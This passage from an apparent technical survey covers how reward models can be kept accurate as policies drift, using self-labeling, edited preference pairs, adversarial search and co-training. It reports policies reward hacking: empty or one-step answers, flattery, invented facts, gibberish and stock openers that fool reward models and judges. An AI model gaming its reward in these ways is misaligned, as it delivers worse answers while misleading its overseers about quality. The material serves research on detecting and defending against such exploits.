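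For the shift experiment, Xu and colleagues reversed 20% of the training labels to leave room for improvement. Pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7% when the unlabeled responses came from the same six language models as the labeled ones. When the unlabeled responses all came from two other models, accuracy rose only to 82.2%, about a fifth of the original gain. Only the unlabeled pool changed, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the reward model ranked the new models' responses. They also didn't train a policy against the reward, so the shift was unrelated to the reward model's errors.

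### Do policies exploit a self-labeled reward?

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained policies as well as a process reward model, which judges each step of a mathematical solution. Their reward model learns only from the judgements of the language model it is built on, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without human labels or an answer key.

After each step, the language model assigns a probability p⁺ to a plus sign, for a correct step, and p⁻ to a minus sign, for an incorrect one. The score for the claim that step j contains the first error is

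$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

If the probabilities of a plus sign after steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The probability that it is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

The method scores about 13 solutions together, using the earlier ones and their proposed labels as context for the later ones. The process reward model then learns to propose labels with a high joint score. However, the joint score was sometimes very high when every solution received the same label, such as "no error", regardless of the actual mistakes. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore added a penalty that applies when more than three quarters of the labels are the same.

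Scoring solutions jointly produced better labels than judging each one separately. The F1 score, which combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, rose by 8 to 13 points on four sets of math problems, including a rise from 26.6 to 39.8 on the hardest set. The reward model still made many mistakes, but it was useful for training. A 1.5-billion-parameter math policy trained with its rewards averaged about 47% on three benchmarks, compared with 43% when the reward came from checking final answers.

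Reward hacking depended on the policy. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B began hacking the unsupervised reward after about 100 training iterations, compared with about 30 for an otherwise similar reward model trained on human step labels. Two policies specialized in mathematics showed no hacking of the unsupervised reward in all 532 iterations, but both hacked the supervised reward. These experiments used a reward model trained once on a fixed set of solutions, so they don't show whether relabeling the policy's own outputs would have helped.

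The exploits also differed. Qwen2.5-7B produced empty or meaningless responses against the supervised reward model, but wrote a single correct step and stopped against the unsupervised one. To find out why, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another reward model with ordinary supervised training, using labels from the unsupervised model. The policy then put an entire solution into one long step rather than returning to empty responses. The researchers conclude that the kind of exploit depends mainly on the pattern of the labels, not on the training algorithm.

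More accurate step labels would probably not remove the single-step exploit. The training reward is approximately the lowest score of any step, so a solution that ends after one correct step avoids the risk of a later mistake. That step is labeled correctly, but the reward does not depend on whether the solution is finished. Adding a final-answer check for 10% of the problems did not prevent the exploit.

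## Can useful preference pairs be made by damaging or editing responses?

A reward model that labels its own pairs tends to repeat its own errors. When a developer makes a pair by editing a response, the label follows from the edit, so no person or model has to judge the finished pair. If the developer changes a key fact in a correct answer, the original should be better than the edited copy, however the reward model scores them. If the developer changes only the wording, the two should tie.

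The label is correct only if the edit changes quality in the intended way. The edit must also not introduce another difference that the reward model could learn instead.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

The simplest method changes the prompt and leaves the responses as they are. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) calls this Robust Reward Model training. It assumes that a preference can depend both on how well each response serves the prompt and on context-free artifacts, which are features of the responses alone, such as length, bold type or a stock opening. Existing labels often can't separate the two. If the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always preferring the longer one.

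To separate them, Liu and colleagues take the two responses to each prompt and add four responses borrowed from two other prompts. Three rules supply the labels:

- Between the prompt's own two responses, the original label stands.
- An own response beats a borrowed one, even if people rejected it in the original comparison.
- Two borrowed responses tie.

Each original pair yields eight new pairs of the second type and six of the third. Because the borrowing is random, a long response is about as likely to lose as to win.

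Most of these pairs are too easy to be useful for training. Liu and colleagues therefore scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. Adding these to the 700,000 original pairs gave 2.4 million in total. The filter probably matters a lot, because it selects pairs where the ordinary model's biases make its predictions less accurate. The chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the final data chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

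The method raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy improved on difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%) but fell on reasoning (94.6% to 90.6%). Liu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on pairs that each reward model had labeled. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the uncorrected rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. Average length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, so the main benefit was similar quality in fewer words. ODIN, an earlier method that removes only the effect of length, achieved most of the same gain, reaching 48.3% on the corrected measure. Leaving out the ties lowered performance by less than a point. Bukharin and colleagues, who used Liu and colleagues' method as a baseline for their adversarial training, also found it effective.

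A reward model can satisfy every rule and keep its bias, although Liu and colleagues argue that the new pairs remove the influence of artifacts altogether. Suppose it gives 0 to any off-topic response and 5 points plus a bonus for length to any on-topic one. Borrowed responses tie, own responses beat borrowed ones, and the longer of two own responses still gets the higher score. The policies' shorter responses suggest that reward models don't fully learn this scoring in practice, though nothing in the data rules it out.

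### Changing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to edit answers. Its method, Crome, assumes that the true reward depends only on the prompt and a few causal attributes of the answer, such as factuality and relevance. Everything else counts as spurious and does not need to be listed. Crome also assumes that the link between causal attributes and reward would stay the same with other labelers or another model writing the answers, which a reward model needs when the policy drifts.

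The method has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash names five causal attributes.
2. It rewrites each answer to raise or lower one attribute and keep the rest. The better version gets the preference label.
3. Pairs of answers also appear under an unrelated question, where they tie because neither is relevant.
4. A filter keeps the pairs that a baseline reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original. With Δ as the score difference within a pair, the loss is

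$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(\Delta)\; -\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

with λ = 1. (The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would push tied answers apart, but its explanation fits the version above.) A tied pair contributes 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

The original pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from a language model. These are the accuracies of Bradley-Terry reward models built on the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model:

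| Training | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench | Difficult chat | Safety | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| Robust Reward Model training | 74.8% | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 69.8% |

The last column gives results for a test with altered inputs, described below. Accuracy improved on unfamiliar data but not on the old kind of data. A method for adapting to new outputs should show this pattern, although none of these tests uses samples from a drifted policy.

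Much of the improvement probably comes from the editing model's knowledge. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, their pairwise model's lead over Robust Reward Model training fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They read the remaining lead as evidence for the causal method itself. A stricter control would use the same amount of compute to have Gemini label ordinary pairs.

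Optimizing against the new reward model, Crome, still makes responses less safe, though by less than optimizing against the ordinary one. In a safety test with pairwise models, choosing the best of 32 responses instead of the best of 2 raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome.

### Writing a response to fit a label

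*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) chooses the preference label before generating the second response. A language model writes a response y₁, the developer picks "more preferred" or "less preferred", and the model writes a second response y₂ to match that label. The instructions list several aspects of quality, such as helpfulness, relevance and completeness, and the model may change more than one. The developer then trains the reward model on these pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

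The appeal is that a language model often makes mistakes when it judges two finished responses, but is better at making one response worse on request. The price is that y₂ no longer looks like a natural sample. Shen and colleagues express the trade-off as a ratio between the probability of a synthetic example and that of a naturally sampled pair with a true label:

$$\beta = \frac{P(l)\;P(y_2\,|\,x,y_1,l,I)}{P^*(l\,|\,x,y_1,y_2)\;P(y_2\,|\,x)}$$

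Here l is the chosen label, I the instructions and P* the true preference. If the ratio were 1 everywhere, synthetic data would train the reward model exactly as real data would.

Shen and colleagues cancel the two label terms by including each pair in both orders, leaving only the shift in the distribution of y₂. But reordering a pair doesn't change whether people agree with its label. With P(l) = 0.5, the label terms contribute a factor of 0.53 if people agree 95% of the time, and a factor of 10 if the edit backfired and they agree 5% of the time. The analysis therefore assumes that the edits succeed.

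The next table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the original datasets for the smallest Gemini model tested. RLCD, an earlier method, creates each pair by prompting once for a good response and once for a bad one.

| Training data | Long-form questions | UltraFeedback | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| RMBoost pairs only | 61.3% | 74.6% | 71.5% |
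| Original labels and West-of-N pairs | 60.9% | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| Original labels and RLCD pairs | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| Original labels and RMBoost pairs | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |

The synthetic pairs helped when combined with the original labels but couldn't replace them. Removing the list of aspects lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points. The lead over RLCD is uncertain because the tests may have been small. Every accuracy in this table is a multiple of 1/256 before rounding, which suggests that each test used only 256 pairs. If so, the standard error is about 2.7 points at 75% accuracy, and the lead on Reddit summaries amounts to two pairs.

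### One flattering answer, three sets of labels

Suppose the policy has learned to flatter. When asked why bread rises, it answers, "What a brilliant question! Yeast releases carbon dioxide, and the dough traps it." Call this answer F. A plain version, P, drops the first sentence. A damaged version, D, keeps the flattery but replaces "carbon dioxide" with "oxygen".

| Construction | Question shown | Pair | Label |
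|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Reward Model training | Bread | F and a flattering answer about tides | F wins |
| Robust Reward Model training | Bread | Two answers about other topics, one flattering | Tie |
| Crome, accuracy lowered | Bread | F and D | F wins |
| Crome, unrelated question | Tides | F and D | Tie |
| Crome, style variant | Bread | F and P | Tie |
| RMBoost, "less preferred" | Bread | F and a worse rewrite | F wins |
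| RMBoost, "more preferred" | Bread | F and a better rewrite | The rewrite wins |

The pair F and D teaches the reward model to value accuracy, but not how to treat flattery, because both versions contain it. The tie between F and P teaches it to ignore flattery. Crome's main version leaves out such paraphrase pairs, which were tested only in a variant, because Srivastava and colleagues worry that changing the style will also change the content.

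A tie can also be too generous to the flattering response. If people dislike flattery, P should win, and only the last row might produce that label. Even there, the rewrite will drop the flattery only if the editor is told to remove it or prefers the response without it.

Ties also have to outnumber the old labels to remove most of a bias. Suppose people chose the flattering response in 60% of pairs that were otherwise equal. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels adds 0.41 points to the reward for flattery. Adding an equal number of ties lowers the average label to 55% and the extra reward to 0.20. With nine times as many ties as old labels, the extra reward falls to 0.04.

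### Old data or policy samples?

Edits adapt a reward model to a changing policy only if the edited responses come from that policy. None of the three papers did this. Liu and colleagues rearranged an old preference dataset. Their reward model later labeled new samples from the policy but was never trained on them. Srivastava and colleagues edited UltraFeedback answers. Shen and colleagues generated new responses, but from PaLM 2-L, a large general-purpose model, rather than the policy they were aligning. *DynaCF* (2026), which edits surface features with fixed rules, likewise prepares all its pairs before training starts.

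All three constructions could use policy samples, since none needs a human label for the response it edits. But if 90% of the policy's answers contain flattery, only 18% of random pairs contain one flattering and one plain answer, so most ties would give no information about flattery. Borrowing answers from the SFT model as well would restore the contrast, but the SFT model's answers would also have to appear under their own prompts. Otherwise flattering answers would keep beating plain ones, and the reward model would learn to value flattery more. No experiment covered here tests these inferences, so there is no figure for gold agreement on policy samples or recovery fraction for any of these methods.

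### What the editor leaves behind

Language models asked to edit a response can change more than the instructions ask for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make those reviews start with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one example the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which looked like a penalty for opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the typos had caused the entire difference.

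A reward model can learn such traces in place of quality. If the edited copy wins in 90% of training pairs, a Bradley-Terry model with no other information learns to score the editor's style 2.2 points higher. If it wins half the time, the style has no effect on the score. Crome and RMBoost use edited copies as both winners and losers, which helps, although Crome's filter could upset the balance. A dataset made only by damaging good answers lacks this balance because the edited copy always loses, even when the damage comes from a generator trained specifically to corrupt reasoning steps.

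Balance doesn't help when the trace an edit leaves depends on the direction of the edit. In RMBoost's question-answering data, the preferred response was usually the longer one, so the pairs teach a preference for length, which a drifting policy tends to exploit. Srivastava and colleagues expect a similar side effect when a change in clarity alters length, and use the ties under unrelated questions to counter it. Their theorem bounds the error by a term that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes, but it assumes perfect edits, which would not have this side effect.

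Reber and colleagues correct their measurements by comparing the rewritten response with a second rewrite made from it, so that both texts contain the unintended changes that rewriting introduces. The correction is exact if these changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward is additive. The same method could produce training pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) contains suitable prompts. One makes an answer vaguer, and another makes the vague version concrete again at roughly the same length.

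An audit can catch edits that fail outright. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) uses a second model to compare the original and edited responses in both orders, and keeps a pair only if both verdicts match the intended label. This removes some bad labels, but it again requires the judge that editing was supposed to replace, and it doesn't detect stylistic traces of editing in correctly labeled pairs.

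Even clean edits may not resemble the policy's own best answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model trained naively on rewrites or a stronger model's answers gives the wrong reward for the policy being trained. They recommend scoring responses against written criteria, which are less sensitive to artifacts in those responses.

### Edits that should change nothing

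In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on RewardBench examples, using 28 alterations that should each preserve the meaning or at least the ranking of the two responses. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from the same family as the gold model in several experiments described earlier.

| Alteration | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
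|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and responses | 91% | 92% |
| Typos from neighboring keys | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt and responses | 91% | 75% |
| Final-answer formats swapped in math problems | 95% | 73% |
| Letters replaced with identical-looking ones | 90% | 59% |
| "# bad" after each line of the better code, "# good" after each line of the worse | 93% | 22% |
| Each code sample followed by the other, which never runs | 93% | 15% |

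The math result is more informative than the others, because some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning and the code alterations are deliberately misleading. In RewardBench, the final answer appears in a LaTeX box in every correct math solution and under a heading in every wrong one. Part of the reward model's apparent skill in math was a preference for the box, which a policy could easily exploit.

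Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. With s as the score in the training data and ỹ as a paraphrase of the response y, the loss for each example is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2, \qquad \alpha = 10$$

On difficult chat questions, the drop in accuracy caused by altering the questions shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of this improvement came from lower accuracy on the unaltered questions, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the altered questions rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. On safety questions, accuracy fell on both the unaltered and altered versions. In best-of-64 sampling, a language-model judge preferred the new reward model's choices in up to 59% of cases.

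The second term of this loss contains no label, so a developer could apply it to policy samples and their paraphrases. Wu and colleagues used only an existing dataset, so this remains untested. The term would make scores more consistent, but it would also keep an exploit's score high if paraphrasing preserves the exploit, as it does with flattery.

### Exploits that nobody edits for

Shen and colleagues state that their method assumes whoever writes the instructions knows every criterion of quality. Crome avoids listing spurious features, but the paper leaves open whether it resists entirely new ones.

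Some evidence suggests that robustness extends beyond the edits used in training. Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrases, yet their reward model also lost less accuracy under the other alterations. Liu and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of chosen responses, and their method made the reward model less likely to select responses with that opening. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses a similar test, with up to eight small blue diamonds scattered through each response. However, the opening and the diamonds are surface features whose meaning doesn't depend on the prompt.

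Invented facts are harder to handle because they look like content and fit the prompt. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, a reward model scored fabricated details about nonexistent studies higher than an admission of uncertainty. Robust Reward Model training would label such a fabrication as better than any answer borrowed from another prompt. Crome could penalize it only if the editor identified the study as nonexistent, and RMBoost might add more invented details when prompted for a more complete answer.

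Editing responses can also help show what a reward model rewards. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model compares a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one and proposes a feature that explains the difference in score. It then adds the feature to one response, removes it from the other, and checks whether the scores move as predicted. Applied to policy samples, this could reveal a new exploit while it is spreading, but someone would still have to decide whether the feature deserves its reward. *HARVE* (2026) starts from known exploits. Its 1,203 matched pairs of good and exploiting responses cover 13 patterns, and all eight reward models in the study failed severely on some of these patterns. A small set of such pairs is enough to remove the corresponding directions from a reward model's final layer without retraining.

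## What is gained by training a second policy to find the reward model's mistakes?

Edited responses teach a reward model about flaws that somebody thought of in advance. A second policy trained to search for responses that the reward model overrates could also find unexpected flaws.

The idea goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems. It points out that a learning system has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, because the system can look for loopholes while the reward function stays fixed. The paper suggests making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations the system rates highly but a human rates poorly. This agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checks. The paper also considers combining several reward functions, but warns that some bad behavior may fool all of them.

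The paper did not test the proposal, and Bukharin and colleagues argue that human checks would make it expensive. Their method, Adv-RM, keeps the search but replaces the human with a second reward model.

### How Adv-RM works

The search starts from a copy of the SFT model, called the adversarial policy. Two reward models score each of its responses: the target R₁, whose mistakes the developer wants to find, and a second model R₂. Both sets of scores are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With T(x) as the target's average score for the SFT model's responses to prompt x, the adversarial policy receives the reward

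$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x)\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant C should make a response that misses the threshold worse than any that passes it. (The appendix gives C as −25, which would do the opposite in this formula, so the code presumably adds it.)

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the second model's score counts most. Suppose two responses pass the threshold, one scoring 1 on the target and −3 on the second model, and the other scoring 6 and 2. With λ = 10, the first gets a reward of 31 and the second gets −14. With λ = 1, both would get 4, and the search could settle on good responses that both models score well, but to different degrees. Equal weights reduced the search's success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold reduced it to zero.

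A filter then keeps only responses that pass the threshold and cause at least 1.96 standard deviations more disagreement than the SFT model's responses do. Without the filter, the success rate was 73%.

Each remaining response is paired, as the rejected response, with a chosen SFT response to the same prompt that has an above-average target score. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. The attack stopped succeeding after two rounds.

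### Disagreement in place of a human label

If one reward model ranks a response above another and a second model reverses the order, one of them must be wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, but Adv-RM always treats the second model's ranking as correct.

This rule would work poorly for ordinary disagreements. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language-model judges on response pairs with trusted labels. Six frontier judges were right on 89% of pairs on average and five smaller open-weight judges on 66%, with an error correlation between the two groups of only 0.07. These figures imply that when a frontier judge and an open-weight judge disagree, the frontier judge is wrong only about one time in six, so always siding with the open-weight judge would produce mostly wrong labels. With two equally accurate judges, the rule would be right half the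 time.

Adv-RM does better because it searches for responses that the second model scores extremely low, while the target's score only has to be above average. If the two models are about equally reliable, the best estimate of quality lies between their scores, so scores of 1 and −3 suggest a poor response. In the gold-model experiments, larger disagreement was associated with lower quality among adversarial responses, but barely so among ordinary ones.

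This reasoning depends on the second model staying reliable on text unlike anything in its training data. If that model gives low scores to unusual but good answers, the search will find those too, and the new pairs will train the reward model to score them low.

### How often the search succeeds

In the gold-model setting, the target and the second model were 8-billion-parameter networks that differed only in their random seed. Under the strict criterion described earlier, which requires a very low gold score, Adv-RM succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts and all held-out prompts. A policy trained ordinarily against the same target, for three times the optimal number of steps, met the criterion on 2.9% of training prompts and 1.3% of held-out prompts. Adv-RM had four attempts per prompt and used the one with the most disagreement.

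Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models. The table shows how often human raters and two language-model judges confirmed that the response the attacked model scored higher was worse. The last column gives the human confirmation rate for ordinary overoptimization.

| Target | Adv-RM, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Overoptimization, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
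| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to the long texts with gibberish described earlier, and the largest model to text without punctuation.

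Four annotators judged 50 samples per method, so the human figures below 100% have standard errors of 5 to 6 points. The annotators could call two responses equally good, so some unconfirmed pairs are ties rather than wrong labels.

The 24% from Llama 405B is harder to explain. The responses may have fooled this judge, but the counting rule may also have contributed. A judge's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses swapped places, so inconsistent judgments would also have lowered the figure.

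Another possible cause is that the judge is a Llama model and the 70-billion-parameter target is built on one. The other two targets are not built on Llama models, and on those the judge came within three points of the human raters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same mistakes when they share a developer or a base architecture. Three targets are too few to establish the cause, but a developer would be wise to choose a judge from a different model family than the target.

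Judges can also err in the other direction. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of a synonym-replacement attack's results against the Skywork model, while people confirmed 20%.

A policy can learn to fool a judge without being trained to find its mistakes. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy in training degenerated into writing only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, consistently rewarded them even though it had a reference answer.

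### What retraining buys

Retraining the reward model on the adversarial responses lets reinforcement learning run two to three times as long before quality declines, but barely raises the best gold reward. With an ordinary reward model, the policy performed best after 50 steps in the gold-model setting and after 80 steps with human preference data.

The overall RewardBench score barely changed. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on difficult chat questions and from 89.4% to 90.7% on reasoning, but fell by about a point on ordinary chat. Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep, so it isn't an independent test.

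Most of the extra computing time goes into the search. Ordinary RLHF took 224 GPU hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 hours for the search and 32 for retraining, for a total of 672 over two rounds. This total seems to exclude the time needed to train a second reward model if the developer doesn't already have one.

At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, the additional 448 hours cost about $900, which would pay for roughly 3,000 human comparisons at the *AlpacaFarm* price of $300 per thousand. Bukharin and colleagues did not test spending the same money on labels for the policy's latest responses, so the recovery fraction is unknown.

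About 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the adversarial responses aren't very diverse.

The way the pairs are built may be part of the problem. In every added pair, the preferred response comes from the SFT model and the rejected one comes from the search, so the reward model can fit them all by favoring text that resembles the SFT model's. This preference would act much like a stronger KL penalty, slowing the policy's decline without raising its peak, which is roughly what the experiments found. It would also penalize a policy for good answers that the SFT model would never write. This explanation is an inference, and testing it would require pairs in which the unusual response is better.

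Adv-RM kept training more stable than did two methods that need less compute, averaging several reward models and subtracting their disagreement from the reward. Robust Reward Model training, which also needs less compute and uses responses from other prompts, came closer to Adv-RM's stability, and a developer could combine the two.

### Would the trained policy make the same discoveries?

A mistake that only a dedicated search can find may never affect ordinary training. In the gold-model setting, the search found mistakes on over 90% of prompts, but ordinary overoptimization found them on about 3%. The overoptimized policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

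*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) noted that an agent can't necessarily give its reward model arbitrary inputs, because it has to produce them by acting in its environment. This restriction is weaker for a language model, which can in principle write any text. In practice, the KL penalty limits what it writes, and so does starting training from fluent, sensible responses.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) show how far a search can go without those limits. Their search uses only the target reward model's score, with no second reward model and no KL penalty. They train a language model by reinforcement learning but scramble its output before the reward model scores it. In one version, a fixed table replaces nearly every token with another, which turns fluent text into gibberish.

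The target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave the scrambled text an average score of −18 before the policy's training and 44 afterwards, compared with 17 for GPT-5's answers. All 800 test responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3, so the model doesn't reward gibberish in general.

An ordinary policy probably wouldn't discover these sequences, because it would have to write a lot of low-scoring nonsense first. In another version of the attack, responses cut off after 1,792 tokens scored only about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored over 30. Zhang and colleagues recommend adversarial training on such examples but haven't tried it. Labeling the examples would be easy, since gibberish is clearly worse than a sensible answer. The benefit for RLHF is less clear if policies never produce such sequences.

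Adversarial responses also transfer poorly from one reward model to another. Bukharin and colleagues saw weak transfer for the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is partly because the attacks on the other two models used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron as the second model, so the search favored responses to which it gave low scores. Poor transfer makes a second model more useful, since it is less likely to share the target's weakness. But it also means a developer must run a new search for every reward model, including each retrained one.

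Training a reward model against one kind of attack only partly protects it against another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models without a search policy, using perturbations that take little compute. These included typos, token swaps chosen with the model's gradients, inserted sentences and small changes to the token embeddings. Training on the combination reduced the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 95% to 65%. Swaps that a language model proposed as plausible in context still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, although they needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49.

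Tamber and colleagues then trained policies against these reward models. Judged by Gemini 3 Flash, those policies won about 46% of comparisons with policies trained against an ordinary reward model, and lost 39% to 43%. The differences are small but statistically significant, and the policies also stayed closer to their starting point. The experiments didn't include Adv-RM, so it is still unclear whether a separate search policy is worth training when simple perturbations already help.

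### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM can't find a mistake that both reward models make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no method can detect such a mistake from the scores alone. In simplified form, model j's score is the true quality q plus an error e_j, and for any number h

$$r_j = q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

A reward model's score is the response's quality plus the model's error, so raising the quality by h and lowering every model's error by h changes neither the scores nor the disagreements between models. If two models both give a response 2 points, it may be worth 2, or it may be worth −3 with a shared error of 5. Telling these cases apart takes outside evidence or an assumption about the errors. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM misses responses that every reward model overrates.

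The best models often make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies and are each right 91% to 93% of the time. At 92% accuracy, this correlation means that when one model misjudges a pair, another has about a 60% chance of misjudging it too. Two smaller judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. These figures come from ordinary benchmark pairs, so the overlap on adversarial text could be larger or smaller.

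A second model that is very different from the target will share fewer of its errors, but if it is also much less accurate, its low scores are weaker evidence that a response is bad.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that their method did better than Adv-RM against flattery and cheating on code tests. They attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases shared through the training data.

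REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), needs no second reward model because it labels each response as good or bad according to which policy wrote it. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, it uses a policy trained on the human preferences. At each step it considers the policy's most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward model's score, which should produce a good response with a low score. To find overrated responses, it uses a policy trained on flipped preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. REFORM searches for such responses for 5% of the training pairs, keeps the ones that the reward model ranks wrongly, and retrains the reward model with the corrected labels.

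On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones when the test responses contained misspellings, repetition, capital letters or padding, and they remained as accurate on unaltered pairs. The labels depend on the assumption that steering a good policy toward low scores still produces good responses. Where the reward model is right about what makes a response bad, steering may make the response worse. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check a sample of the responses, but did not filter out the bad labels before training.

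Neither method is likely to correct a preference that came from the human labels themselves. The labelers in Ziegler and colleagues' study rewarded copied sentences, so any two reward models trained on their choices would probably reward copying too. Invented facts may be easier to catch. The two reward models in Wang, Du and colleagues' study learned from the same pool of comparisons, yet the Qwen-based one led policies to invent facts and the Llama-based one led them to refuse. A search that targets the Qwen model and uses the Llama model as the second reward model might find invented facts, and swapping their roles might reveal needless refusals. No experiment has tried either search.

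## What happens when the policy and the reward model are trained against each other?

Adv-RM keeps the reward model fixed while a search policy attacks it. Beigi and colleagues also freeze the reward model while one policy attacks it and a second network learns to recognize the exploits. Co-training instead alternates between training the policy to score higher and training the reward model on the policy's latest responses.

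Co-training keeps the reward model's training data current, but it doesn't show which new responses are bad, so each method needs another source for that judgement.

### Adversarial Preference Optimization

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Cheng and colleagues, 2023) relies on reference responses, which the paper calls golden. The policy π and the reward model r play a game over a single objective:

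$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{gold}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q_r)<\eta_2,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})<\eta_1$$

The policy's updates raise its average score, and the reward model's updates lower that score relative to the golden responses. P is the human preference probability and Q_r is the reward model's estimate of it, so the first constraint keeps the reward model consistent with the old human comparisons. The second constraint is the usual limit on how far the policy can move from a reference model.

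Each round has three steps:

1. The policy answers every prompt that has a golden response.
2. A new reward model trains on two sets of pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. In one set, the golden response beats the policy's response. The other contains the old human comparisons, with an adjustable weight.
3. The policy writes four responses to each of a different set of prompts, and learns from the new reward model's scores.

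This can help correct an exploit such as flattery. Suppose 90% of the policy's responses flatter the user and 10% of the golden responses do. When exactly one response in a pair flatters, the flattering response loses 81 times out of 82. In the earlier flattery example, the reward model learned from the old comparisons to give flattery a bonus of 0.41 points. Adding an equal number of these golden pairs turns that bonus into a penalty of 0.82. Training on such pairs would also penalize a useful habit that the policy has and the golden responses lack.

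### Where the golden responses come from

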